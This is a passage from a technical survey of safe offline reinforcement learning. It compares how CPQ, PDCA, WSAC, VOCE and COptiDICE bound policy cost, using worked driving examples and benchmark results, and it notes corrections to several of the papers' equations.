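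$$\min_{Q_c}\;2\max_{w}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\big(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma Q_c(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[Q_c(s,\pi)-Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_c(s,\pi)$ is the average prediction over the policy's actions in state $s$. The last term favours critics that make the policy look costlier than the recorded actions. It is the same difference that the less severe version of conservative Q-learning penalises, with the sign reversed. The first term measures how badly the critic violates the Bellman equation. Positive and negative errors could cancel in a plain average, so the loss takes the worst case over a set of weights $w$, which can single out any part of the data where the errors share a sign.

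Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the last term, because the paper's main algorithm listing prints a plus, which would select the critic with the lowest cost estimates. The equation in the text and the practical version of the algorithm both have a minus.

The one-state example shows how this pessimism differs from CPQ's. Let the weights range from 0 to 4, where 4 is how often the policy chooses $b$ divided by $b$'s share of the data. With exact averages, the loss is lowest when both estimates equal the true cost of 0.5, so $b$'s rarity alone doesn't raise its estimated cost. Raising the estimate for $b$ would violate the Bellman equation on the records that contain $b$, which would increase the loss by more than the last term would reduce it.

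If $b$ is instead missing from the data altogether, no record constrains its estimate, which rises to the maximum that the class of critics allows. For step costs of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, that maximum is 10. The policy still takes $b$ a fifth of the time, so the Bellman equation for $a$ raises the estimate for $a$ to about 6.6. The method therefore avoids CPQ's penalty on rare actions, but absent actions that the policy keeps using still inflate the estimates for other actions, as they do in CPQ.

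The pessimistic critic also has a limited role in PDCA, Hong and colleagues' algorithm. It guides the policy, while a separate, neutral estimate of the policy's total cost sets the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier depends on whether the policy is over or under budget, so a deliberately high estimate would set it incorrectly. But a neutral estimate has no safety margin and must be accurate for every policy that arises during training, so the guarantee requires the data to cover all candidate policies, including dangerous ones. With that coverage, PDCA comes close to the best policy within the budget, and tightening the budget slightly turns approximate compliance into exact compliance.

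Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that covering all policies would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action. Their method, WSAC, uses nearly the same adversarial critic but replaces the adjustable multiplier with a large fixed penalty $\lambda$. The penalty applies only where the policy's estimated cost exceeds that of a reference policy, such as a clone of the recorded drivers. The data then have to cover only the reference policy, but the guarantee is also only relative to that policy. Up to statistical and optimisation errors and a term that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the reference and has no higher cost. If the reference drivers have an expected cost of 12, the guarantee allows a cost of about 12, whatever the budget.

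Both groups tested their methods offline. Hong and colleagues found that neither CPQ nor COptiDICE beat PDCA on reward and cost together in simulated driving and running tasks, though a transformer-based method generally did better than all three. Wei and colleagues report results for four tasks, with cost normalised so that 1 is the limit:

| Task | WSAC: reward / cost | CPQ: reward / cost | BC-Safe: reward / cost |
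|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.49 |
| CarCircle | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.57 / 0.65 |
| PointButton | 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 3.10 | 0.12 / 0.69 |
| PointPush | 0.07 / 0.52 | −0.01 / 2.39 | 0.20 / 1.35 |

WSAC was the only method in the comparison to stay within the cost limit on all four tasks. CPQ stayed within it on the two circle tasks, but its cost was two to three times the limit on the other two, so raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions was not enough there. WSAC earned clearly more reward than behavior cloning on the safe trajectories in the circle tasks, and matched it on PointButton. On PointPush, behavior cloning on the whole dataset, without a cost critic, earned a reward of 0.13 at a cost of 0.67, which was more reward than WSAC earned and still within the limit.

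## Turning the raised cost estimates into a policy

CPQ uses its cost critic to filter actions. In each state, an action passes if its estimated cost is at most the budget $\kappa$, and the rest of the algorithm values every other action at zero. Because the penalty has raised the estimated costs of unfamiliar actions above the budget, the filter removes them along with actions that led to collisions in the data.

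The filter first enters the training of the reward critic. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the action passes the filter and 0 if it fails. Xu and colleagues multiply the predicted reward of each possible next action by $m$, so the target for a recorded step becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[m(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose the policy is 14 metres behind the stopped lorry, where it brakes with probability 0.7 and swerves with probability 0.3. Braking has a predicted reward of 50 and a predicted cost of 3. Swerving has a predicted reward of 80, which is pure extrapolation, and a predicted cost of 12, which the penalty has raised above the budget of 8. If the recorded step before earned a reward of 1, the ordinary target is $1+0.99\times(35+24)\approx59$. The filtered target leaves out the swerve because it is over budget, which gives $1+0.99\times35\approx36$, so the extrapolated reward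 no longer affects the earlier step's target.

The filtered target is also lower than 50.5, the target for a policy that always brakes. The filter counts the swerve as worthless instead of leaving it out of the average, so the earlier state gets a low value as long as the policy still swerves.

The policy, also called the actor, is then trained on a filtered objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[m(s,a)\,Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

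At 14 metres, the current mixture scores 35 and a policy that always brakes scores 50, so training moves probability from swerving to braking.

Automatic tuning of the penalty strength $\alpha$ does not guarantee that the filter rejects every flagged action. The tuning targets an average estimate of 1.5 times the budget across flagged actions, but the filter tests each action separately. With a budget of 8, for example, two flagged actions with estimates of 5 and 19 meet the target because their average is 12, yet the action with the estimate of 5 passes the filter. Setting the target 50% above the budget makes such cases rarer. Logging the share of flagged actions that pass the filter would show how often they occur.

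### Why a filter and not a price

Xu and colleagues first tried the standard approach, in which the policy maximises $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts to the budget. This worked poorly with the distorted cost critic in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. They switched to the filter because the penalty changes the cost critic's loss but not the reward critic's, so the policy could maximise reward values and use the cost estimates only to exclude actions.

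The Lagrangian objective depends on the size of the estimated cost, while a filter only checks whether the estimate is above a threshold. If the conservative penalty raises an action's estimated cost from 9 to 30, and both values are above the threshold, the Lagrangian objective for that action falls by a further $21\lambda$ but the filter's decision stays the same. Overestimated costs can also raise $\lambda$. A policy with a true cost of 6 and an estimated cost of 9 appears to exceed a budget of 8, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until reward hardly matters. PDCA, described above, avoids this by updating $\lambda$ with a separate, neutral cost estimate.

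But inflation is harmless to the filter only if it doesn't push an action's estimate over the limit. With a limit of 8, the filter rejects an action whose true cost is 6 if its estimate is 9, and the leak of inflated estimates from flagged actions to familiar ones produces such errors. The filter also discards useful information, since it treats an action with an estimated cost of 7.9 as fully acceptable and one with 8.1 as worthless.

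### Reweighting actions by priced cost

VOCE, the method of Guan and colleagues, combines a raised cost critic with a price after all. It separates the choice of better actions from the training of the policy network. For each state, it first computes a target distribution $q$ by reweighting the current policy:

$$q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

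It then fits the policy network to $q$ by maximising $\mathbb E_{a\sim q}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, which is ordinary supervised learning with weighted actions. The temperature $\eta$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best-scoring actions. Both $\lambda$ and $\eta$ come from a convex minimisation problem that the algorithm solves for every batch:

$$\min_{\lambda,\eta\ge0}\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\eta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\tfrac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\kappa+\eta\epsilon .$$

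The tolerance $\epsilon$, set to 0.1, limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and the current policy.

Suppose the car can stay behind a slow lorry, with a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 4, or overtake, with a predicted reward of 16 and a predicted cost of 12. The current policy does each half the time. With a multiplier of $\lambda=0.75$, both actions score 7, so their weights are equal and the expected cost stays at 8. With $\lambda=1$, staying behind scores 6 and overtaking scores 4. If $\eta=2$, the share of overtaking then falls to about 27% and the expected cost to about 6.2.

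CPQ's filter rejects overtaking because its cost of 12 exceeds the budget of 8, which leaves a reward of 10. The even mixture earns 13 within the same budget. The mixture is allowed because the constraint limits average cost, but a method that evaluates one action at a time can't find it. A designer who doesn't want a car to overtake dangerously on half its trips needs a different constraint.

VOCE's protection has two limits. First, the tolerance restricts how far each step moves from the current policy, not how far the policy is from the data, so many small steps can still lead to actions that no driver took. Only the two pessimistic critics reduce that risk. Second, Guan and colleagues derive the cost constraint for starting states, as the original problem requires, but their algorithm listing draws its batches from all recorded transitions. States near the end of a trip have little cost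 ahead of them, so an average over all states can understate the cost of a whole trip. An implementer should draw starting states separately for the update of $\lambda$.

VOCE's use of a multiplier seems to contradict what Xu and colleagues found in their preliminary experiments. One possible explanation is that VOCE's penalty weight fell toward zero during training, so the multiplier would be applied to a less distorted critic.

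### When zero is not a pessimistic value

Xu and colleagues describe the zero for rejected actions as a pessimistic estimate. That holds under their assumption that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, because zero is then the lowest possible value. Many tasks violate this assumption, for example by giving a small negative reward for each second that passes or for moving away from the goal.

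If the only safe action has a value of −5, the policy moves toward the rejected action, because the filtered objective counts rejected actions as 0. The same error occurs in the backup, where a next state full of rejected actions contributes 0 and is therefore valued above one with a safe but slow way out. The training curves may not show the problem, because the objective rises as the policy gets worse.

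One remedy is to add a constant to every reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 0.1 per step raises all values by 10 in a process that never ends, so the safe action's value rises from −5 to 5. But if an episode can end early, the constant also rewards the policy for prolonging it, which may change the best policy. The constant also increases the penalty for rejection, because a rejected action now loses a larger value, so the policy becomes more cautious about any state where some of its actions fail the filter.

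Another remedy is to replace the zero with a true lower bound, such as the lowest reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. If no step earns less than −0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is −10. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains the reward critic under a constraint that keeps its average value for unsafe and out-of-distribution pairs below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that actions leading to unsafe states get lower reward values than safe actions, even when all the values are negative. The paper penalises reward as well as cost because a raised cost critic can still miss some highly rewarding actions that are unsafe or poorly covered by the data.

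### When no action passes

If every action in a state fails the filter, the actor objective there is zero whatever the policy does. The state then provides no gradient for training, even though some actions may be much safer than others. Five metres behind the lorry, full braking might have an expected cost of 30 and accelerating one of 90. Both exceed 8, so the objective is zero for both, and the policy's behaviour in this state depends on what its network learned from other states.

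The raised cost estimates also change the reward critic. When no next action is acceptable, the target for the preceding action shrinks to the immediate reward $r$, as if the trajectory had ended. Guan and colleagues criticise CPQ for this because cutting trajectories short makes it hard to find policies with high reward. The cut is useful when the next state really has no safe action, since it steers the policy away from that state, but when the cost estimates wrongly rule out safe actions, it removes reward that the policy could have earned safely.

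The leak can make this failure self-sustaining. In the one-state example of the previous section, automatic tuning ended with cost estimates of 2.1 for the familiar action $a$ and 3.0 for the rare action $b$, against a budget of 2. Once both estimates exceed the budget, nothing shifts the policy, so it keeps taking $b$ a fifth of the time. This keeps the penalty on $b$ in place, along with the inflated estimate for $a$. If each step earns a reward of 1, the reward critic's value for both actions drops from 10 to 1.

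As $\alpha$ rises from roughly 0.054 to 0.083, only $a$ passes and the policy moves toward it, so training can still escape if the policy moves quickly enough. In Xu and colleagues' implementation, the actor's learning rate was a hundredth of the critics', so the policy probably lags behind.

A related problem arises even when some actions pass. In continuous control, programs often train the policy by differentiating the objective with respect to the sampled action. The factor $m$ is constant on either side of the limit, so its derivative is zero on both sides and the gradient does not reflect the jump between them. If reward increases with speed and the estimated cost crosses the budget at 30 metres per second, the gradient at 29 pushes the speed up, while the gradient at 31 is zero and does not bring it back down. Methods that only reweight the probabilities of sampled actions avoid this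 problem because they compare the value at 29 with the zero at 31.

A simple fix for both problems is to minimise estimated cost wherever the filter rejects an action. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, which trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their mean. The method compares this upper estimate with the budget to decide which objective to optimise, so a policy over the limit can receive an objective that lowers cost instead of a flat one. According to the paper, a drawback is that the upper estimate leaves fewer policies to choose from.

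### A fresh budget in every state

The original problem limits the expected cost from the start of a trip. CPQ applies the full limit again in every state, to the cost from that state onwards. The policy satisfies the original constraint if the cost estimates are correct and every action it takes in the starting states has an estimated cost within the limit, but difficulty arises when those actions exceed it.

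Suppose cost measures wear, the budget is 10, and there is no discounting. A trip begins on a mountain road with an unavoidable cost of 6. It ends on a motorway, where driving fast has a cost of 8 and driving slowly has a cost of 1. On the motorway, both speeds are within the budget, so the policy drives fast for the extra reward. This makes the estimated cost at the start $6+8=14$, so every action there exceeds the budget.

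The violation appears on the mountain road, where nothing can reduce it, but not on the motorway, where driving slowly would bring the total down to 7. A multiplier would handle this case because it penalizes wear wherever it occurs. Also, if trips last 1,000 steps, only one record in a thousand is a starting state, so even a useful signal there would have little effect on training.

The same rule can be far too strict. Suppose one trip in a hundred meets ice, and the best response to ice has an expected cost of 50, while other trips have an expected cost of 2. The overall expected cost is $0.01\times50+0.99\times2\approx2.5$, which is within a budget of 8. But on ice, every action has an expected cost above 8, so the filter rejects them all. It gives the policy no reason to choose the response that costs 50 over one that costs 90, and the reward critic ignores any reward after the ice.

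In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) account for past cost by making the remaining budget part of the state. After a step with cost $c$, the exact remainder of a discounted budget $b$ is $(b-c)/\gamma$. They show that tracking this remainder works in deterministic settings but can leave no admissible action when outcomes are random. They replace it with an update that preserves the constraint on average.

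### Converting a limit on episode cost

As noted earlier, a limit on undiscounted episode cost needs converting before a filter can compare it with a discounted critic. If cost is spread evenly over an episode of $N$ steps, a limit of $\kappa_{\text{ep}}$ corresponds to

$$\kappa=\frac{\kappa_{\text{ep}}}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives this formula for costs of 0 or 1 per step. With a limit of 10 over 200 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted limit is $0.05\times86.6\approx4.3$.

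Code published by members of the group behind the standard benchmark uses a conversion of this kind. In CVPO, an online safe-learning method, the conversion depends on the discount factor and the episode length, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The documentation warns that cost estimates become unstable unless episodes have a fixed length, and CVPO's developers changed their simulated tasks so that episodes end only at the step limit. The version of CVPO in FSRL, the benchmark's companion package for online learning, also takes a cost limit, a discount factor and a maximum number of steps.

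The right threshold also depends on how the critic treats that step limit. Many implementations continue the Bellman update past a time limit, as though the task went on. For a steady cost of 0.05 per step, the critic then predicts a total of $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$, so a policy exactly at the episode's cost limit fails a threshold of 4.3. The matching threshold is 5, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* recommends this approximation for long episodes.

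If the critic does stop counting costs at the end of the episode, the threshold becomes too loose in later states. With 50 steps to go, a steady cost of 0.05 per step gives a discounted total of about 2.0, so a threshold of 4.3 permits more than twice the intended rate.

The converted threshold also depends on the assumption that costs are spread evenly over the episode. In the 200-step example, a cost of 19 at step 150 is almost twice the episode limit, but it passes because its discounted value at the start is about 4.2. A cost of 5 in the first step fails, even though it is only half the limit. Collisions in particular are rarely spread evenly, so the threshold needs checking against the timing of costs in the log. A simple check is to compute the total and discounted cost of every recorded trip and count the trips that meet one limit but not the other.

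Some experimental evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *SaFormer* (2023) tested a method that models sequences of recorded steps and takes the cost limit as an input. The method was competitive with the comparison methods when the limit applied to discounted cost. When the limit applied to undiscounted cost, all the comparison methods broke the constraint. The methods also differ in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the conversion. A later method, *C2IQL*, avoids the assumption of even costs by learning to recover the undiscounted total.

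### What CPQ's guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 has one part about cost and one about reward. For every state in the dataset, it states that after enough iterations

$$\hat V_c(s)\le\kappa\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|V_r^*(s)-\hat V_r(s)\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g}}\right)\sqrt\delta .$$

$V_r^*$ is the value of the best safe policy that the dataset supports, and $\delta$ bounds the squared error of each reward update. Of all the states that the learned policy visits, the one with the least data has a share $g$ of the dataset. An action counts as familiar if it is at least $\epsilon$ times as frequent in the data as under the policy.

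The first part concerns the estimated cost, $\hat V_c$. It holds because the policy selects actions that pass the filter, so their average estimate is at most $\kappa$. This assumes that at least one action passes in every state and that zero is a pessimistic reward. Bounding the true cost also requires estimates that are never too low. Theorem 1 guarantees this for a tabular critic with exact Bellman targets, because the surcharge is never negative. Neither condition holds for a neural network trained on a finite log, and the theorem does not cover states outside the data.

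The reward part is too loose to be informative in practice. Xu and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.995$, which makes the bound about 2.3 million times $\sqrt\delta$ even without the coverage term. Values can be at most 200 times the largest reward per step, so the bound excludes nothing unless $\sqrt\delta$ is below about a ten-thousandth of that reward. With continuous states, $g$ is practically zero and the second term has no useful limit.

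The printed theorem also reverses the role of $\epsilon$. As stated, the bound tightens as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, when the policy is allowed to take rarer actions. The derivation in the appendix ends with $1-\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$, so the bound should tighten as the policy stays closer to the data. Xu and colleagues use the theorem to advise shrinking the bound by adjusting the detection threshold $d$, and with this correction, the stricter test gives the tighter bound.

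### CPQ's original experiments

In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah. The cost of each step was the torque applied to the joints, a proxy for motor wear. Each dataset held 2 million transitions. Half came from a policy trained with a safe-learning algorithm under a cost limit of 30. The rest came from a policy trained only for reward, which earned more reward but exceeded the limit.

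The limit applied to discounted torque. With $\gamma=0.995$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 30 corresponds to an undiscounted total of about 151 if the torque is spread evenly over the episode. Every method was trained for 500,000 steps and tested on ten episodes after every 5,000 steps.

CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian while staying within the cost limit. The other baselines were the extended version of *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, which diverged as described above, and behavior cloning on the safe half of the data.

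For the threshold $d$, Xu and colleagues tried the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the recorded actions' scores. A threshold at the 50th percentile flags half of those actions. This helps explain the wrongly flagged actions that sometimes kept CPQ's cost below the limit.

When trained with several different limits in experiments, CPQ also adapted to each. A new limit requires no new data, but it changes the filter and therefore the reward critic, so the policy needs retraining.

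These tasks suited the method. Torque produces a cost at every step, so the critic has many examples to learn from and the difference between discounted and total cost is small. Half of the logged data also came from a policy that already met the limit, so safe actions were common. Collisions are rarer and more sudden, and CPQ scored much worse on navigation tasks in later benchmarks.

### VOCE's experiments

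Guan and colleagues used four navigation tasks in which a simulated point robot or a small car drives to a goal or presses one of several buttons. Fixed hazards and movable vases surround the goals, and the button tasks add fast-moving obstacles. They collected the data with CVPO at three stages of its training and filtered it so that 40%, 60% or 80% of the trajectories met the cost limit. Each category contained 10 million steps.

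The comparison methods were BCQ-Lagrangian, COptiDICE and C-CRR, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier to an offline algorithm that imitates the better recorded actions. VOCE earned the highest reward on all four tasks, averaged over three random seeds. It met the cost limit on the two goal tasks with all three data mixtures and exceeded it only on the button tasks.

The experiments did not include CPQ as a comparison, so they do not test Guan and colleagues' argument that CPQ cuts trajectories short. The mixtures also differed in reward as well as safety, because data from later stages of training had higher reward and lower cost. The better results with 80% safe trajectories may therefore partly reflect more skilful driving.

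A separate experiment kept the collecting policy the same and varied only the mix of safe and unsafe trajectories. Reward was highest when 70% to 90% of the trajectories were safe. With only safe trajectories, reward fell and cost sometimes rose, which suggests that the cost critic needs some examples of violations.

When Guan and colleagues also removed the pessimism from the reward critic but kept it in the cost critic, reward clearly fell. This supports the argument in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* that raising cost alone is not enough, at least for a method whose action weights depend directly on both critics. CPQ uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates and otherwise relies on its filter.

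Training was stable over a wide range of tolerances $\epsilon$, up to 1, but slowed down when $\epsilon$ was very small and could become unstable when it was much larger. The main practical drawback is slow training. Each step took about 3.1 seconds, compared with 0.11 for BCQ-Lagrangian and 0.04 for COptiDICE, mostly because of the extra critic networks. After training, only the policy network runs, and choosing an action took about 0.3 milliseconds.

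## Bounding cost by reweighting the dataset

CPQ and VOCE raise the estimated cost of individual actions. COptiDICE has no cost critic and instead conservatively estimates a single number, the weighted average of the recorded costs.

The weights come from the policy's stationary distribution, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

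These shares add up to 1, so averaging the cost over them gives a cost per step. The limit is therefore also per step, $\bar\kappa=(1-\gamma)\kappa$, which is 0.08 in the driving example.

Let $d_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of the records. The ratio $w=d^\pi/d_{\mathcal D}$, called the stationary distribution correction, turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's visits, so $\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[c]=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[w\,c]$. In the log with equal numbers of cautious and aggressive drivers, the expected costs of 4 and 20 correspond to 0.04 and 0.20 per step. Weights of 1.5 on the cautious records and 0.5 on the aggressive ones give $0.5\times1.5\times0.04+0.5\times0.5\times0.20=0.08$, which equals the limit. The difficulty is finding weights that a real policy could produce.

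### A linear program over visits

Expected reward and cost are both linear in $d$, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program. Lee and colleagues start from this program and subtract a penalty for moving away from the data:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{d}[r(s,a)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d_{\mathcal D})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_d[c(s,a)]\le\bar\kappa,$$

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

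Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The second line is the Bellman flow constraint, which requires the time spent in a state to match the trips that start there plus the arrivals from other states. Without it, the program could put all its weight on fast driving along an empty motorway and none on the slip road that leads there. Any $d$ that satisfies the constraint corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$.

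The penalty comes from *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), a predecessor from a year earlier that deals only with reward. It equals $D_f=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[f(w)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, such as $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. It compares visit frequencies instead of action probabilities, so it also penalises a policy whose individual actions are common in the log but lead to states that are rare there. The strength $\alpha$ is unrelated to CPQ's penalty weight of the same name.

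### From constraints to weights

Nobody can solve this program directly, because it contains the unknown transition probabilities $P$. The way around them is to attach a multiplier to each constraint: a price $\lambda\ge0$ for the budget and a number $\nu(s)$ for the flow constraint of each state. (This $\nu$ is unrelated to the distribution in CPQ's loss.) Collecting everything that multiplies $d(s,a)$ gives

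$$e(s,a)=r(s,a)-\nu(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\lambda c(s,a).$$

If $\nu(s)$ is read as the value of a state, $e$ is the advantage of an action: how much better it is than the state's usual prospects, after paying for cost at the price $\lambda$. Substituting $d=w\,d_{\mathcal D}$ then gives

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,\nu}\;\max_{w\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[w\,e-\alpha f(w)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda\bar\kappa .$$

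Every term is now an average over records or starting states. Because $\nu$ takes only a state as input, no term includes the policy's next action, and training never requires a network to estimate the value of a swerve that no driver made. This removes the source of extrapolation error in a critic.

The inner maximisation splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. Setting the derivative $e-\alpha f'(w)$ to zero gives

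$$w^*(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\,(f')^{-1}\big(e(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big),$$

which for the quadratic $f$ is simply $\max(0,\,1+e/\alpha)$. A record with zero advantage keeps its weight of 1, better ones gain weight, and sufficiently bad ones drop out.

The two driving styles make a complete example if the process has a single state and the car chooses a style at every step. Let cautious driving earn a reward of 1 per step and aggressive driving 2, with $\alpha=1$:

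| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=12.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on cautious records | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight on aggressive records | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward per step | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Cost per step (limit 0.08) | 0.16 | 0.08 |

At a price of 12.5, the advantages are $1-12.5\times0.04=0.5$ and $2-12.5\times0.20=-0.5$, with $\nu=0$, and the weights follow from the formula.

### One convex loss

Substituting $w^*$ into the objective leaves a minimisation over only $\nu$ and $\lambda$. For the quadratic $f$, each record contributes $e+e^2/(2\alpha)$ when $e$ is above $-\alpha$, and the constant $-\alpha/2$ otherwise. This function is convex and $e$ is linear in $\nu$ and $\lambda$, so the loss is jointly convex in both. In the example, the loss at the solution is 1.125, which matches the reward of 1.25 minus a penalty of 0.125.

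The derivative of the loss with respect to $\lambda$ is $\bar\kappa-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[w^*c]$, so minimising the loss raises $\lambda$ whenever the reweighted cost exceeds the limit. This is the usual multiplier update, but here the same loss also trains $\nu$. This single loss replaces the separate objectives for critics, actor and multiplier in the Lagrangian methods described earlier. It is convex when $\nu$ is a table, but not in the network's parameters when $\nu$ is a neural network.

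With no discounting, the flow constraint no longer fixes the total of $d$, so Lee and colleagues add the condition that the shares sum to 1, with its own multiplier. This version suits a limit on episode cost, because converting that limit to a per-step limit requires no assumption about when in the episode the cost occurs. For example, if every trip lasts 1,000 steps, a limit of 8 collisions' worth of cost per trip is 0.008 per step.

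The advantage contains an average over next states, but each record holds only one. Lee, Jeon and colleagues prove that using the single recorded outcome gives an upper bound on the true loss, with equality when the environment is deterministic. In random environments, however, this approximation can distort the weights. Suppose a risky overtake has an average advantage of zero, with lucky outcomes at $+0.5$ and unlucky ones at $-0.5$, equally often. The correct weight for the overtake is 1. With $\alpha=1$, the lucky records receive 1.5 and the unlucky ones 0.5, so if all the collisions are among the unlucky ones, the reweighted cost is half the true cost. OptiDICE can avoid part of this error by fitting a second network to the average advantage of each state and action, and computing the weights from that. COptiDICE computes them from the single outcome, but its continuous-control experiments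 used deterministic simulators, where the problem does not arise.

### An upper bound on the policy's cost

The approach so far compares a plain estimate of cost with the limit. Lee and colleagues tested this naive version and found that it often broke the constraint. A cost estimate from a finite log is always somewhat wrong, and if the optimiser stops exactly at the limit, any underestimate puts the true cost over it.

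They therefore replace the plain estimate with the highest one that a slightly different dataset would have produced. Write $x=(s_0,s,a,s')$ for a sample with its starting state. For fixed weights $w$, the bound is the solution of

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d_{\mathcal D})\le\epsilon,$$

together with a flow constraint on $\tilde p\,w$. The maximisation moves probability toward costly samples, the Kullback–Leibler limit $\epsilon$ restricts how far it may move, and the flow constraint requires the reweighted visits still to fit together as the visits of a policy.

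A stripped-down case shows the size of the effect. Let all weights equal 1, drop the flow constraint, and suppose that 10% of the samples have a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 0. The bound is then the largest share $q$ of costly samples for which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}\le\epsilon .$$

For $\epsilon=0.02$, reweighting counts each costly sample 1.65 times and each zero-cost sample 0.93 times, which raises the estimated cost from 0.10 to a bound of about 0.165. The bound is 0.131 at $\epsilon=0.005$ and 0.257 at $\epsilon=0.1$.

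For small $\epsilon$ there is a handy approximation. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that maximising an average over a small divergence ball adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation. For the KL limit used here,

$$\text{bound}\approx\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[wc]+\sqrt{2\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal D}(wc)},$$

or $0.10+\sqrt{0.04\times0.09}=0.16$ in the example.

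The variance is that of $w\,c$, so the margin grows when a policy relies on few records. Suppose a policy gives weight 10 to a tenth of the samples and weight 0 to the rest, and a tenth of the samples it uses are costly. Its plain estimate is again 0.10. If the average weight has to stay at 1, as the flow constraint implies, the bound at $\epsilon=0.02$ is about 0.33, twice as high as before. The method thus handles poor coverage by penalizing policies that have little evidence behind them, without labelling any action as unfamiliar. This penalty depends on recorded costs, though, so if the samples a policy uses contain none, the bound is zero whatever $\epsilon$ is.

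A margin also lowers the reward. In the two-style example, a margin of 0.02 forces the plain estimate down to 0.06. The weight on aggressive records then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, $\lambda$ rises from 12.5 to about 15.6, and the reward per step drops from 1.25 to 1.125.

### The log-exponential loss

Solving for $\tilde p$ sample by sample would be slow, so Lee and colleagues again use multipliers, $\tau\ge0$ for the KL limit and $\chi(s)$ for the flow constraint. The best $\tilde p$ has a closed form, and the bound becomes the minimum of

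$$\ell(\tau,\chi)=\tau\log\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,\big(c+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\big)+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0)}{\tau}\right)\right]+\tau\epsilon .$$

Before normalisation, the maximisation scales each sample by this same exponential. A small $\tau$ concentrates the average on the highest-cost samples, while a large $\tau$ leaves the weighting of the data nearly unchanged. In the simplified case, the minimum is at $\tau\approx1.74$, where $\ell$ equals 0.165, as it should.

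At each step, COptiDICE updates $\nu$ using the convex loss, $\tau$ and $\chi$ using $\ell$, and $\lambda$ using the gap between $\bar\kappa$ and $\ell$. Only the naive version is therefore a single convex problem. Adding the bound makes several objectives depend on one another again, although the policy network still does not affect the weights or the multiplier.

$\ell$ is an upper bound only if the weights satisfy the flow constraint. If they do, the unchanged dataset is one of the candidates for $\tilde p$, so the maximum can't be lower than the plain estimate. During training the weights satisfy the constraint only roughly. In the extreme case where every weight is 0.5, no reweighting of the samples can bring the average weight to 1, so the constrained problem has no solution and $\ell$ has no minimum. Setting $\chi$ to the same value in every state and lowering that value then reduces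 $\ell$ without end, and $\lambda$ falls for no good reason. Lee and colleagues apply a gradient penalty to both networks, which limits how steeply $\chi$ varies between states but not its overall level. Dividing the weights by their average removes this failure. An implementer should log the average weight, the plain estimate and $\ell$ side by side, and distrust any stretch of training in which $\ell$ is the lowest estimate of cost.

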